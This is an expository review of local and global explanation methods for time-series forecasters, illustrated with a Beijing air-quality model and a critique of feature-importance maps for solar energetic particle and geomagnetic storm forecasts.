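# Global and Local Explanations of Time-Series Forecasting Models in the Physical Sciences

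## Local and global explanations of a forecasting model

Scientists forecast many physical processes, such as river flow, weather and bursts of radiation from the Sun, with computer models fitted to past measurements. Such a model can forecast well without its users understanding why. A neural network, for example, stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and no single weight represents a thunderstorm or a snowpack. Research on explainable artificial intelligence tries to make such models understandable. Local methods explain one forecast, usually by scoring each measurement used to make it. Global methods describe how the model behaves, or what it represents internally, across a whole dataset.

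Many of the tools for explaining forecasts were developed for other problems. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and researchers now use his rule to divide a forecast among measurements. Other methods were developed for classification, where a model picks a label for a picture or a patient. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that the usual output in Earth science is a quantity with units, so the sign and size of an explanation carry meaning that a label doesn't. Many of the methods also treat their inputs as if they varied independently, but in a time series one hour's temperature closely resembles the last.

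### One forecast of Beijing's air

A forecaster is a function f. It takes in a window X, the values of D variables at T successive times, and returns values for one or more times still to come:

ŷ = f(X), where X is a table of T × D numbers.

Tunyi (2026), in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*, studied a model that forecasts air quality in Beijing. The model is a temporal convolutional network, a neural network that slides small filters along the time axis. Its input window holds 24 time steps of 11 variables, including the concentration of PM2.5 (particles less than 2.5 micrometres across), dew point, temperature, wind direction and precipitation, so each forecast depends on 264 numbers. The network forecasts all the variables for the next step, but most explanation methods need a single output, so let f(X) be the forecast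 of PM2.5 alone, where X is the window of inputs x₁ to x₂₆₄.

A local explanation of a forecast is a table of the same shape as the input table, but with a score in place of each measurement. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik, 2020) shows these scores as a heatmap, with time along one axis, variables along the other, and separate colours for inputs that raise the forecast and inputs that lower it.

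The simplest score is the sensitivity, which is the gradient of the forecast with respect to each input:

sᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Suppose the forecast's sensitivity to the latest temperature reading is −3 micrograms per cubic metre per degree. Raising that reading by a tenth of a degree then lowers the forecast by about 0.3 micrograms per cubic metre, provided the other 263 inputs stay the same. Meteorologists have long computed the same quantity for their physical models by running a linearised version of the model backwards.

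Sensitivity measures how a forecast responds to a small change in an input, so it is a poor guide to what accounts for the forecast's level. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. A pollution forecasting model could easily behave the same way. If its forecast stops changing with wind speed once the wind is strong enough to clear the air, its sensitivity to wind in a gale is zero, even though the wind is the reason the forecast is low.

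Attribution methods get round this by explaining a difference. They compare the forecast at the actual input x with the forecast at a reference input x′, the baseline, and divide the gap among the inputs. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, does so by moving in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and collecting the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

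Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the difference between the input and the baseline. In the flat-topped example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½ and the difference is 2, so x receives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output. In general the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, for which Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

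Shapley values divide up a difference by another route. Imagine revealing the 264 measurements one at a time, and noting after each one how far the expected forecast has moved. The amount that a measurement moves it depends on what is already on the table, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over all the sets of inputs that leave out input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected forecast when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built this into a family of methods called SHAP. Adding the φᵢ to a base value, the average forecast with nothing known, gives the forecast being explained. They also proved that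 Shapley values are the only additive scores with three desirable properties. The proof takes v as given, but defining v is a problem because somebody has to decide what an "unknown" temperature is. Most software fills in unknown inputs with values from other records, without regard to the inputs it has kept. In Beijing this can produce air whose dew point is above its temperature, a combination that hardly ever occurs in nature (an "off-manifold" input). With 264 inputs the sum also has about 10⁷⁹ terms, so programs approximate it.

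Integrated gradients and Shapley values often agree, but they can differ. For example, a forecaster might return the smaller of two inputs, as when the scarcer ingredient limits a chemical reaction. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while Shapley values assign ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". Explanations also often disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

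### What a baseline does

The baseline determines what is being explained, so two explanations of the same forecast can differ and both be correct. If a January forecast of heavy pollution is compared with an average day of the year, much of the difference may be due to the cold. If it is compared with an average January day, the cold contributes much less, and the difference is mostly due to whatever made that day unusual for the season.

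Sarpong and Commey show that changing the baseline can change an explanation even when the model and its output stay the same. Their example is the function f = x₁·x₂, evaluated at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign ½ to each input. From a baseline of (1, 0), they assign 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from its baseline value.

The usual default baseline is a row of zeros, which is often a bad choice. Ozyegen and colleagues warn that in regression a zero does not mean that a measurement is missing, so a model will treat a temperature of zero degrees as a cold day. They instead replace a removed input with its mean over either the window or the dataset. Means can also be unrealistic, since averaging a strong north wind and a strong south wind gives a calm that may seldom occur. Higgs and colleagues suggest physically meaningful references, such as the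 climatological average for that date or another forecast of the same situation. That seems right, but the scientist still has to choose one, and a heatmap is nearly impossible to interpret if its baseline is not reported.

### From one forecast to many

An obvious way to get a global explanation is to average local ones, which Ozyegen and colleagues mention as a simple extension of their heatmaps. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, use the same procedure for a single window or a whole dataset. They add a small smooth bump to the input, rerun the forecaster, and divide the change in the forecast by the size of the bump. Whether an explanation is local or global therefore depends partly on how many forecasts it covers.

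Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023), in *TsSHAP*, put three scopes on a formal footing. In their scheme a local explanation concerns the forecast for one point in time: why is PM2.5 at noon on Tuesday so high? A semi-local explanation covers an interval, such as the whole of next week, and pools the scores of the successive forecasts within it. A global explanation concerns the trained forecaster itself, and would say which inputs it relies on most over the entire record. (Their own examples are about selling jeans.)

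TsSHAP explains a forecaster by training a second model, made of decision trees, to reproduce its past forecasts from readable quantities such as "the value three steps ago" or "the maximum of the last six". It then computes Shapley values for the trees. On forecasters with a known rule, it finds the rule. For one that repeats the value from 52 weeks earlier, it ranked the 52-week lag highest. However, its global explanations were less faithful than its local ones. Raykar and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between changes in the forecast and changes in the scores when they disturbed the series. For the forecaster that did best on this measure, a six-step moving average, the correlation was 0.654 for local explanations, 0.658 for semi-local ones and only 0.244 for global ones. The tree model also tended to be less accurate at reproducing complicated forecasters, which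 most need explaining.

Averaging signed local attributions gives a score near zero to an input that raises half the forecasts and lowers the other half. TsSHAP avoids this cancellation by taking absolute values at the global scope, but this discards the direction of the effect. Averaging over fixed time steps also blurs events, because the same gust of wind may fall at step 5 in one window and step 19 in the next. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) instead groups similar events, such as rises, falls and peaks, wherever they occur, and reports the typical time and size of the events in each group. The method is for models that classify series, so a forecasting version would still need to be built.

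Other global explanations rank the inputs by importance without using local scores. In a forest of decision trees, impurity importance measures how well each input sorts the training cases. SAGE, a global relative of SHAP that Sarpong and Commey describe, applies Shapley's formula to the model's accuracy, so it scores each input by how much it reduces error. An input that moves the forecasts far in the wrong direction could therefore rank high on mean absolute SHAP and low on SAGE.

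Tunyi ranks the variables for Beijing using a table of the probabilities the forecaster gives each next value, given the recent history sorted into coarse bins. Dew point ranked first. Influence peaked at the latest reading and faded over four steps, and replacing everything older with a fixed filler changed the forecasts by 0.046 on average, just inside the tolerance of 0.049. Tunyi concludes that the forecaster is provably insensitive to the other twenty steps, but an average below the tolerance supports only a weaker claim, because older readings could still matter in rare windows. The ranking also adds up influence on all the forecast variables, so dew point may rank first partly because it predicts its own next value.

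### Response curves and internal features

A ranking gives no shape. For that, scientists plot response curves, of which the commonest is partial dependence. To draw it for the latest wind speed, set that reading to 1 metre per second in every window of the dataset, leave everything else alone, and average the forecasts. Then do the same for 2, 3 and so on. In symbols the curve for input j is

PDⱼ(z) = E[ f(z, X₋ⱼ) ]

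where X₋ⱼ stands for all the other inputs. With two inputs fixed at once, the result is a map instead of a curve. Like SHAP, the recipe can create impossible weather. Accumulated local effects, an alternative that *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reviews, averages the gradient only over windows in which the input really was near z, and adds up these local slopes.

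Both kinds of curve are averages, which can hide differences between observations. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* by drawing a separate curve for each observation. If wind clears the air on some days and brings in smoke on others, the individual curves slope in opposite directions, and their average may be nearly flat.

Unlike the methods above, a probe examines the values inside the network. Researchers run the forecaster on many windows, record the values in one of its layers, and train a simple model, often a linear one, to predict a known physical quantity from them. Probes are most interesting when the network never received that quantity as an input, as with the depth of the air layer in which Beijing's pollution mixes. If the probe succeeds on windows it was not trained on, the layer contains information about that depth. The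 forecaster may not use this information, since a probe can pick up a by-product that the later layers ignore.

A probe can detect only properties that researchers choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, instead breaks the forecaster's internal values into features, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. *TSAE* (2026) applies this method to a forecaster of electricity-transformer data. For selected features, it plots average activity against a physical measure of the input. It then deletes a feature, leaving the rest of the forecaster frozen, and measures how much the forecast shifts. For comparison, it deletes a control feature that is active equally often but tracks the physical measure less closely. Unlike a probe, deletion tests whether the forecast depends on the feature.

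Global methods are less mature than local ones for time series. *INSIGHTS* (2026), which selects a small set of informative segments for a person to inspect, reports finding no reliable global method for time-series prediction that works on any type of model. This claim holds only if TsSHAP is not counted as reliable, since it already offered such a method for single series, though its global scores, given above, were weak.

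The terminology is also unsettled. Ji, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Explainability in Solar Energetic Particle Event Prediction*, combine global explanations with "ad-hoc feature mapping", which they do not define. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) argues that researchers use even the established labels "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" inconsistently. The safest reading of "ad hoc" is probably the literal one, a method built for one model or one scientific question, which is roughly what Higgs and colleagues mean by "bespoke".

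"Global" can also describe a model's training data rather than its explanation. A global forecasting model is a single model trained on many series, such as one network for all the monitoring stations in China, instead of a separate model for each station. Ozyegen and colleagues trained their models on 100 series at a time and explained them one forecast at a time, so they gave local explanations of global models.

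### A rule that averages cannot show

An invented forecaster shows how far a global summary can fall short even when every number in it is correct. Let x₁ be +1 when the wind over a city blows from the south and −1 when it blows from the north. Let x₂ be +1 when crops are burning to the south and −1 when they are burning to the north. Smoke reaches the city when the two agree, and the forecaster has learned exactly this:

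f = x₁·x₂

An output of +1 means dirty air and −1 means clean air. Suppose wind and fires are independent and each takes its two values equally often.

With nothing known, the expected forecast is 0. Knowing only the wind leaves it at 0, because the fires are as likely to be on one side as the other, and knowing only the fires leaves it at 0 too. All the movement comes when the second fact arrives, whichever that is. Each input arrives second in half of the orders, so

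φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(x₁x₂ − 0) = x₁x₂/2

and φ₂ is the same.

| Wind x₁ | Fires x₂ | Forecast | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The signed averages suggest that neither input matters, while the absolute averages correctly suggest that both matter equally. But the absolute averages would be the same for a very different forecaster, g = ½x₁ + ½x₂, in which wind and fires simply add. The Shapley values of g are x₁/2 and x₂/2, with signed means of 0 and absolute means of 0.5. A single local explanation can also fail to distinguish the two forecasters. At (+1, +1), both return +1, and each input has a Shapley value of +0.5 in both. A second case, such as (−1, −1), is needed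 to tell them apart.

Partial dependence distinguishes g, whose curves slope, from f, whose curves are flat. But anyone who saw only the flat curves of f would conclude that the forecaster ignores both wind and fires. Individual curves in the style of Goldstein and colleagues would reveal the mistake, because half of them rise from −1 to +1 and half fall from +1 to −1, but they would not show what separates the two halves. That requires the two-variable map, a checkerboard with +1 where the signs agree and −1 where they differ.

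This toy model has only one pair of inputs to map. The Beijing forecaster has 264 inputs and 34,716 pairs, so an analyst has to suspect the right pair before mapping it. If the rule multiplied three such inputs, every two-variable map would also be flat. A global method covers more forecasts than a local one, but what it can reveal depends on the form of summary its designer chose.

### The explanation, the model and the air

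Suppose an attribution gives dew point the largest share of a high PM2.5 forecast in Beijing. The attribution is faithful if the model really relies on dew point to that extent; faithfulness concerns only the model. One can test this by changing the dew-point readings and checking whether the forecast moves as the scores imply, but a poor result is hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, or from the artificial inputs that the test creates. Higgs and colleagues warn that even an explanation that matches a scientist's prior understanding can misdescribe the model.

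An explanation can be faithful to the forecaster even when the forecaster is wrong about the air. The forecaster may have learned a link between moist air and haze that held in the training years but will fail once the factories move. Checking this requires physics or new observations. A faithful explanation of a mistaken forecaster should look physically wrong, so a scientist who discards explanations for that reason may be discarding the useful ones.

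A feature can help a model forecast an outcome without causing it. Dew point could help to forecast PM2.5, in the model and in reality, only because southerly winds bring both moisture and smoke. Drying the air would then not reduce PM2.5. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference, and that the results are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which users rarely state. The causal language in some papers needs care for the same reason. Tunyi computes "interventional effects" by fixing a past reading and measuring how the predicted probabilities shift, and says outright that these effects are properties of the stand-in model, not of the process that generated the data. An arrow from dew point to PM2.5 in the resulting "causal graph" therefore represents a dependence within the forecaster.

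## Solar particle storms: ranking measurements across all forecasts

The Sun occasionally throws out a burst of fast protons, electrons and heavier ions, called a solar energetic particle event. Solar flares accelerate some of the particles, and shock waves from coronal mass ejections (huge clouds of magnetised gas that leave the Sun) accelerate others. The particles can damage satellites and harm astronauts, and in extreme cases they reach Earth within tens of minutes. Researchers have only a few hundred recorded events to learn from. *Review of Machine Learning Models for Solar Energetic Particle Prediction* (Kasapis, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 machine-learned models for predicting these events. Eleven of them use decision trees, which work well with small datasets and have a built-in way of ranking their inputs.

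In 2025, Ji and colleagues used such a ranking to explain a forecaster across its whole dataset. Their method, global feature mapping, adds up importance scores over many training runs and plots the totals for each measurement against time. On their map, one satellite channel dominates two others. The map probably describes the forecaster fairly. Ji and colleagues also take it as evidence about which protons give warning of a storm, but that claim is much harder to support because the dominant channel is also used to define the events.

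### The forecasting task

The American GOES weather satellites measure proton flux near Earth in three energy channels: at least 10, 50 and 100 million electronvolts (MeV). The channels are nested, so a 120 MeV proton counts in all three. One pfu, the unit of flux, is one proton per square centimetre per second per steradian. The US Space Weather Prediction Center considers a radiation storm to have begun once the 10 MeV channel exceeds 10 pfu for three five-minute readings in a row. Ji and colleagues call an event strong if the flux in this channel exceeds 10 pfu, and weak if it rises above background but stays below 10 pfu.

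Rotti, Aydin and Martens (2024), in *Short-term Classification of Strong Solar Energetic Particle Events*, use an event from September 2017 as an example of a strong one. The 10 MeV flux crossed 10 pfu about four hours after a flare. It kept rising for about nineteen hours and peaked at about 210 pfu.

Ji and colleagues give their forecaster 6, 8 or 10 hours of readings, ending 5, 15, 30, 45, 60, 120 or 180 minutes before the event begins, a gap they call the lag. With a six-hour window and a two-hour lag, the input runs from eight hours to two hours before onset. In the narrowest version of the task, the forecaster separates strong events from weak ones. Two broader versions add quiet periods. One separates strong events from both weak events and quiet periods, and the other separates events of either size from quiet periods.

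Slim-TSF, from *Towards Hybrid Embedded Feature Selection and Classification Approach with Slim-TSF* (2024), makes forecasts from summary statistics instead of raw readings. It slides a short interval along each channel's curve and, at every stop, computes the mean, the standard deviation and the slope of the best-fitting straight line. It then takes the maximum, minimum and mean of these statistics over runs of neighbouring intervals. For example, half-hour intervals moved a quarter of an hour at a time would give 23 intervals in a six-hour window. With three statistics and three channels, that would make 207 features, before counting the extra ones from neighbouring intervals. The features from every channel go into a single random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

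### Importance as a fall in impurity

A decision tree sorts samples by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question splits a group of samples in two, and during training the program picks the question that leaves the two smaller groups least mixed. The measure of mixing is the Gini impurity:

Gini = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the fraction of the group that belongs to class i. A group of 50 strong and 50 weak events has an impurity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Suppose the program asks whether the mean 10 MeV flux over the last half-hour was above some level, and that this sends 45 strong and 5 weak events one way, and 5 strong and 45 weak events the other. Each new group has an impurity of 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The split has lowered the impurity from 0.5 to 0.18, so the feature earns 0.32, weighted by the share of all samples that reached that point in the tree. A feature's importance is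 the sum of its earnings in each tree, averaged over the forest.

Scores from a single forest depend partly on luck, especially when strong events are scarce. Ji and colleagues therefore retrain on datasets resampled at random with replacement, so some events appear more than once and others not at all. The map shows the importance scores summed over 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 resamplings. Features that matter in every run should have higher totals than those that score well by luck in a few.

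### Skill, lag and the 10 MeV channel

Ji and colleagues measure skill with several metrics, including the true skill statistic (TSS), which is the fraction of strong events that the forecaster catches minus the fraction of other cases in which it raises a false alarm. Perfect forecasts score 1 and random ones score 0. Rotti, Aydin and Martens used the same catalogue of events, and their best classifier caught 75 of 77 large events and raised 4 false alarms among 73 small ones, for a TSS of 75/77 − 4/73 = 0.92.

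In all three versions of the task, Ji and colleagues found that skill falls as the lag grows. Short lags gave markedly better results for telling strong events from weak ones. Telling events of any size from quiet periods was harder overall. They plot the scores, averaged over ten resamplings, but do not give the numbers.

The fall in skill with lag may depend on the comparison cases. Rotti, Aydin and Martens (2024), in *Precise and Accurate Short-term Forecasting of Solar Energetic Particle Events*, added 2,460 quiet periods to the catalogue's events and found almost no fall. The TSS averaged about 0.86 on test data, and scores at 60 minutes were less than 2% below those at 5 minutes. Most of their comparison cases were quiet periods, which should be easier than weak events to tell from strong ones. They also used X-ray readings and did not test beyond an hour. Because of differences like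 these, Kasapis and colleagues warn against comparing scores across this literature.

In the importance map, the 10 MeV channel scores far above the other two, and its importance climbs as onset approaches. The 50 and 100 MeV channels score close to zero throughout. This pattern holds for anywhere from 1 to 1,000 resamplings. Ji and colleagues conclude that higher-energy protons are "less predictive" of these events and suggest that future work might focus on low-energy proton measurements.

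### The channel that defines the event

A strong event is defined as one in which the 10 MeV flux passes 10 pfu, so one would expect that channel to rank first. Persistence alone would put it there, since a flux that is already high and rising is likely to be higher in five minutes.

The catalogue's rule for marking the start of an event makes the problem worse. In the first of their two papers, Rotti and colleagues state that a large event begins when the 10 MeV flux crosses 10 pfu, and a small one when it crosses 0.5 pfu. Ji and colleagues use the catalogue's pre-cut slices, so their onsets probably follow the same rule, although they set the lower limit for weak events at 0.1 pfu. If so, the last reading, taken five minutes before onset, is often already close to 10 pfu in a strong event but still below 0.5 pfu in a weak one, so that reading alone is nearly enough to tell them apart.

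Earlier readings can also reveal whether an event is strong. A weak event's window closes before the flux has passed 0.5 pfu, so no reading in it should be higher than that, unless an earlier event has left the flux raised. A strong event has to pass 0.5 pfu on its way to 10. Classifying an event as strong if any 10 MeV reading exceeds 0.5 pfu therefore catches every strong event that took longer than the lag to climb from 0.5 to 10 pfu, with few false alarms. This rule works well at short lags and worse at long ones, because more of the strong events are still below 0.5 pfu when the window closes. A forest that had learned this rule would give nearly all the importance to the 10 MeV channel, most of it near onset.

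That matches everything Ji and colleagues report about telling strong events from weak ones. It doesn't prove that their forest learned the rule, because a real physical precursor in the 10 MeV channel could produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the map which one did. The broader versions of the task have the same problem, because the catalogue also uses the 10 MeV channel to separate events from quiet periods.

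The forecaster can still be useful. An hour's warning that the flux is about to cross the threshold would help an astronaut on a spacewalk, even if the warning is based on the flux already being close to it. But the definition of the events weakens the conclusion about energies, because the map compares one channel that is nearly the same as the label with two that are not.

### How one channel hides another

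Faster protons should give some warning because they arrive sooner. A 100 MeV proton travels at about 43% of the speed of light and would cover the straight-line distance from the Sun in some 19 minutes, while a 10 MeV proton would need nearly an hour. Both take longer in practice because they follow curved magnetic field lines. The 10 MeV channel also registers the early arrivals, since the channels are nested, but against a higher background. In an example from Rotti and colleagues, the mean 10 MeV flux rises from 0.13 pfu in the first of four intervals to 6.3 pfu in the last. The 50 MeV flux rises about tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.54 pfu, even though that channel's importance on the map is close to zero.

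A forest can give almost no importance to an informative feature if another feature carries nearly the same information. Suppose that, at the earlier node of 50 strong and 50 weak events, the best question about the 50 MeV channel splits the events into 44/6 and 6/44. This would lower the impurity from 0.5 to 0.21, a gain of 0.29, which is 90% of the gain from the 10 MeV question. But the program uses only the better question, so at that node the 10 MeV feature is credited with 0.32 and the 50 MeV feature with nothing. Further down the tree, the 50 MeV feature is credited only with what it adds to a sorting that is already mostly done, which is very little if the two channels misplace mostly the same events.

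Statisticians call this masking. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), a doctoral thesis, shows that it inflates the scores of the features chosen for splits and deflates the scores of those they displace. Random forests choose each split from a small random subset of features, which gives the weaker ones a chance. According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), this reduces masking but does not always remove it. The protection would be weak here. If a third of the features come from the 10 MeV channel and each split considers ten at random, fewer than 2% of the draws contain no 10 MeV feature.

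*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, 2019) shows that impurity scores also assign importance to pure noise, and more of it in deep trees. The scores are usually computed on the same data that trained the trees, so a split that fits noise in the training set counts as much as one that would hold up on new events. The paper corrects for this by computing each tree's scores on samples it did not train on. This bias probably matters less than masking for the 10 MeV result, since noise would not favour one channel so heavily, but it could affect the fine detail of the map.

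The best-known alternative is permutation importance. An analyst shuffles one feature's values among the held-out samples, so that they no longer match the events, and measures how much skill the forecaster loses. This ties importance to skill on new data, but correlated features also distort this measure. If the forest can use a near-copy of the shuffled feature, it loses little skill, and both copies look unimportant. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes removing a feature's close correlates before measuring it. The earlier flare paper *Active Region-based Flare Forecasting with Sliding Window Multivariate Time Series Forest Classifiers* (2024) acknowledges that overlapping intervals make such near-copies common in the sliding-window approach.

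Resampling removes none of these biases. If masking takes the 50 MeV channel's score from 0.29 to nearly zero in one run, it will do much the same in most of the others. After 1,000 runs, the totals in the example above would be about 320 and nearly 0, but this larger gap would contain no more information about the 50 MeV channel than the first run did. Resampling reduces only the random scatter that comes from the choice of samples. It also doesn't enlarge the pool of storms. Ji and colleagues trained on 996 samples and tested on 922, almost exactly the sizes of two of the three partitions in Rotti, Aydin and Martens's second paper, which contain 80 and 84 strong events. If the partitions are the same, all 1,000 resamplings draw on the same 80 or so storms.

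Impurity importance also has no sign, so a high score for the 10 MeV channel doesn't show whether high flux pushes the forecast towards or away from "strong", although the direction is easy to guess here. It is harder to guess which of the channel's three statistics is responsible, and Ji and colleagues don't discuss them separately. If the importance comes from the mean flux just before onset, the forest is probably recovering the label directly from its input, whereas importance from the slope several hours earlier may indicate a real precursor.

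### What the paper leaves out

Ji and colleagues contrast their map with local explanations, but they run no local method, so their results can't show what the map adds. They promise a case study of major events in their abstract. The closest they come is an illustration of the Halloween storm of October 2003, which includes telescope images and the three proton curves but no forecast of the storm or explanation of a forecast. In their conclusion, they mention counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the input that would have altered the forecast, but they present none.

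The abstract also gives a different number of events from the body, 341 (including 244 strong ones) rather than 433 (244 strong and 189 weak). The abstract probably repeats an old figure, since 341 matches the original catalogue, *Integrated Geostationary Solar Energetic Particle Events Catalog* (2022), and 433 matches the update in *Analysis of SEP events and their possible precursors* (2023), which added weak events. The difference matters a little because weak events are the comparison class, and a total of 341 would leave only 97 of them.

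The catalogue also includes X-ray flux, which records solar flares, but the importance map covers only the proton channels. The map therefore can't show whether the forecaster would use any signal from the eruption on the Sun, or only particles that have already arrived.

### Explaining one eruption or one storm

*Explainable AI in Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Solar Storms* (Rawashdeh, Wang and Herbert, 2025) examines a related forecaster, a neural network that predicts whether a flare will come with a coronal mass ejection. The network's inputs are 12 properties of the magnetic field in an active region, a patch of the Sun where the field is strong. The paper plots Shapley values, which explain individual forecasts, for all 540 test samples. Total free magnetic energy was the most important property, and high values raised the forecast probability while low values reduced it. An impurity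 ranking would have identified the most important property but not the direction of its effect.

To explain single forecasts, Rawashdeh and colleagues used LIME, which perturbs one sample and fits a simple model to the forecasting model's outputs near that sample. In one forecast of an ejection, a normalised current helicity (a measure of twist in the magnetic field) above 1.34 counted in favour of an ejection. In one forecast of no ejection, a vertical current below −0.81 counted against an ejection. A forecaster could compare these reasons with the latest magnetic map to check whether they make sense for that region.

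*Prediction of Solar Flares Using Photospheric Magnetic Field Parameters with Deep Learning* (2026) explains its flare forecaster with two charts. One ranks the magnetic properties over the whole test set, and the other breaks down a single forecast. In that forecast, three properties, including mean free energy and mean shear, pushed the prediction in one direction, and two measures of magnetic force pushed it in the other. A forecast that results from strong opposing contributions deserves more suspicion than one where all the contributions are in the same direction, and a ranking over all forecasts can't distinguish the two.

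Correlated inputs are a problem for local scores too. In Rawashdeh, Wang and Herbert's data, free magnetic energy has a correlation of 1 with another input, the net current in each magnetic polarity. The data provide almost no basis for crediting one over the other, so whichever ranks higher may do so because of details of training. *Prediction of Major Solar Flares Using Interpretable Class-dependent Reward Framework* (2026) ranks free energy low in its forecaster of major flares. The two forecasters have different tasks and inputs, so the results don't conflict, but neither ranking reliably shows how much free energy matters in solar eruptions generally.

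Averaging over all forecasts can hide which measurements matter most in extreme geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances of Earth's magnetic field. Forecasters often predict an index called Dst or its one-minute version, SYM-H. Both fall below zero as a storm strengthens the current that circles the Earth. *Robust Forecasting and Physical Interpretability of Geomagnetic Storms Using XGBoost and SHAP* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computed Shapley values for Dst forecasts over 34 storms. In moderate storms, the forecasts relied mainly on recent values of Dst itself. In extreme storms, where Dst fell to −121 nanotesla or below, the accumulated energy from the solar wind and long spells of southward magnetic field had much more influence. Extreme storms do the damage, but moderate storms far outnumber them in most records, so a single ranking would mostly describe the moderate ones.

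*t-STEP* (2026) reports a similar shift in a model that forecasts electron content in the upper atmosphere, with SYM-H ranking low on quiet days and high during a storm. The paper treats this as confirmation that the model is rooted in physics, which seems too generous, because SYM-H barely moves on quiet days and an input that barely moves will have small Shapley values in almost any model that uses it. Explanations of index forecasters are also limited in what they can reveal. *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026) points out that a model of Dst goes straight from the solar wind to the index and skips the physical states in between, so its internals need not correspond to anything in Earth's magnetic environment.

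Duty forecasters already watch the 10 MeV channel as onset nears, because the alert depends on it, so a global map showing the channel's importance to the proton forecasting model would add little. A local explanation would be most useful in awkward cases. Rotti and colleagues describe events so close together that the 10 MeV flux is still above 10 pfu from the first when the second begins, and their model then outputs "yes". A local explanation could show that this forecast relied mostly on flux that was already high at the start of the window, and little on any new rise. The duty forecaster would then know that the alert mostly reflected the previous storm. The global map would not show this, because it combines such cases with storms that rose from background levels.

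### Tests that would settle the reading

The most direct test is to retrain the forecaster without the dominant input. Guastavino, Bahamazava and colleagues (2024) did this for geomagnetic storms in *Forecasting Geoffective Events from Solar Wind Data*. The same circularity arises there, because their neural network uses past SYM-H to forecast whether SYM-H will be below −50 nanotesla in the next hour. They ranked the inputs first with SYM-H included and then without it, using a version of permutation importance that shuffles correlated inputs together.

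| Input | Importance with SYM-H (rank) | Importance without SYM-H (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Past SYM-H | 0.558 (1) | left out |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.339 (2) | 0.294 (1) |
| Total energy | 0.333 (3) | 0.218 (3) |
| Solar wind speed | 0.316 (5) | 0.178 (8) |
| North–south magnetic field | 0.230 (10) | 0.261 (2) |

Without past SYM-H, the mean TSS over five test sets fell from 0.874 to 0.715. The network still predicted the start of storms well, but Guastavino and colleagues explain that it could no longer use the fact that a storm already under way will probably continue. They also say that the leading solar wind inputs are almost the same in both rankings, but the north–south magnetic field rose from tenth place to second and was the only one of the ten leading solar wind inputs whose score went up. A southward field lets energy from the solar wind into Earth's magnetic environment,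 so the first ranking had put one of the main physical drivers near the bottom. *Explainable ML for space weather forecasting*, a web page of interactive charts, offers the same comparison for individual storms, showing the contributions to one-hour forecasts made with and without past SYM-H.

The equivalent test for the proton forecaster is to drop the 10 MeV channel and retrain at each lag. If skill falls sharply, Ji and colleagues are right that the higher energies add little. If it barely changes, the 10 MeV channel was masking the others, and their near-zero scores are an artefact. Rotti and colleagues' design allows a similar test that needs less computation, since it trains a separate classifier on each channel and combines their votes. Scoring each classifier alone would show how much each channel can predict without the others.

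Comparing the forest with the one-line rule about 0.5 pfu would show whether it had learned more than the definition of a strong event, which dropping the channel would not. If the forest hardly beats the rule, there is little else to explain. A better remedy is to start every event at the same level, such as when the 10 MeV flux first passes 0.5 pfu, and predict which events will go on to reach 10 pfu. The final reading would then no longer reveal the outcome, and any remaining importance would be more informative.

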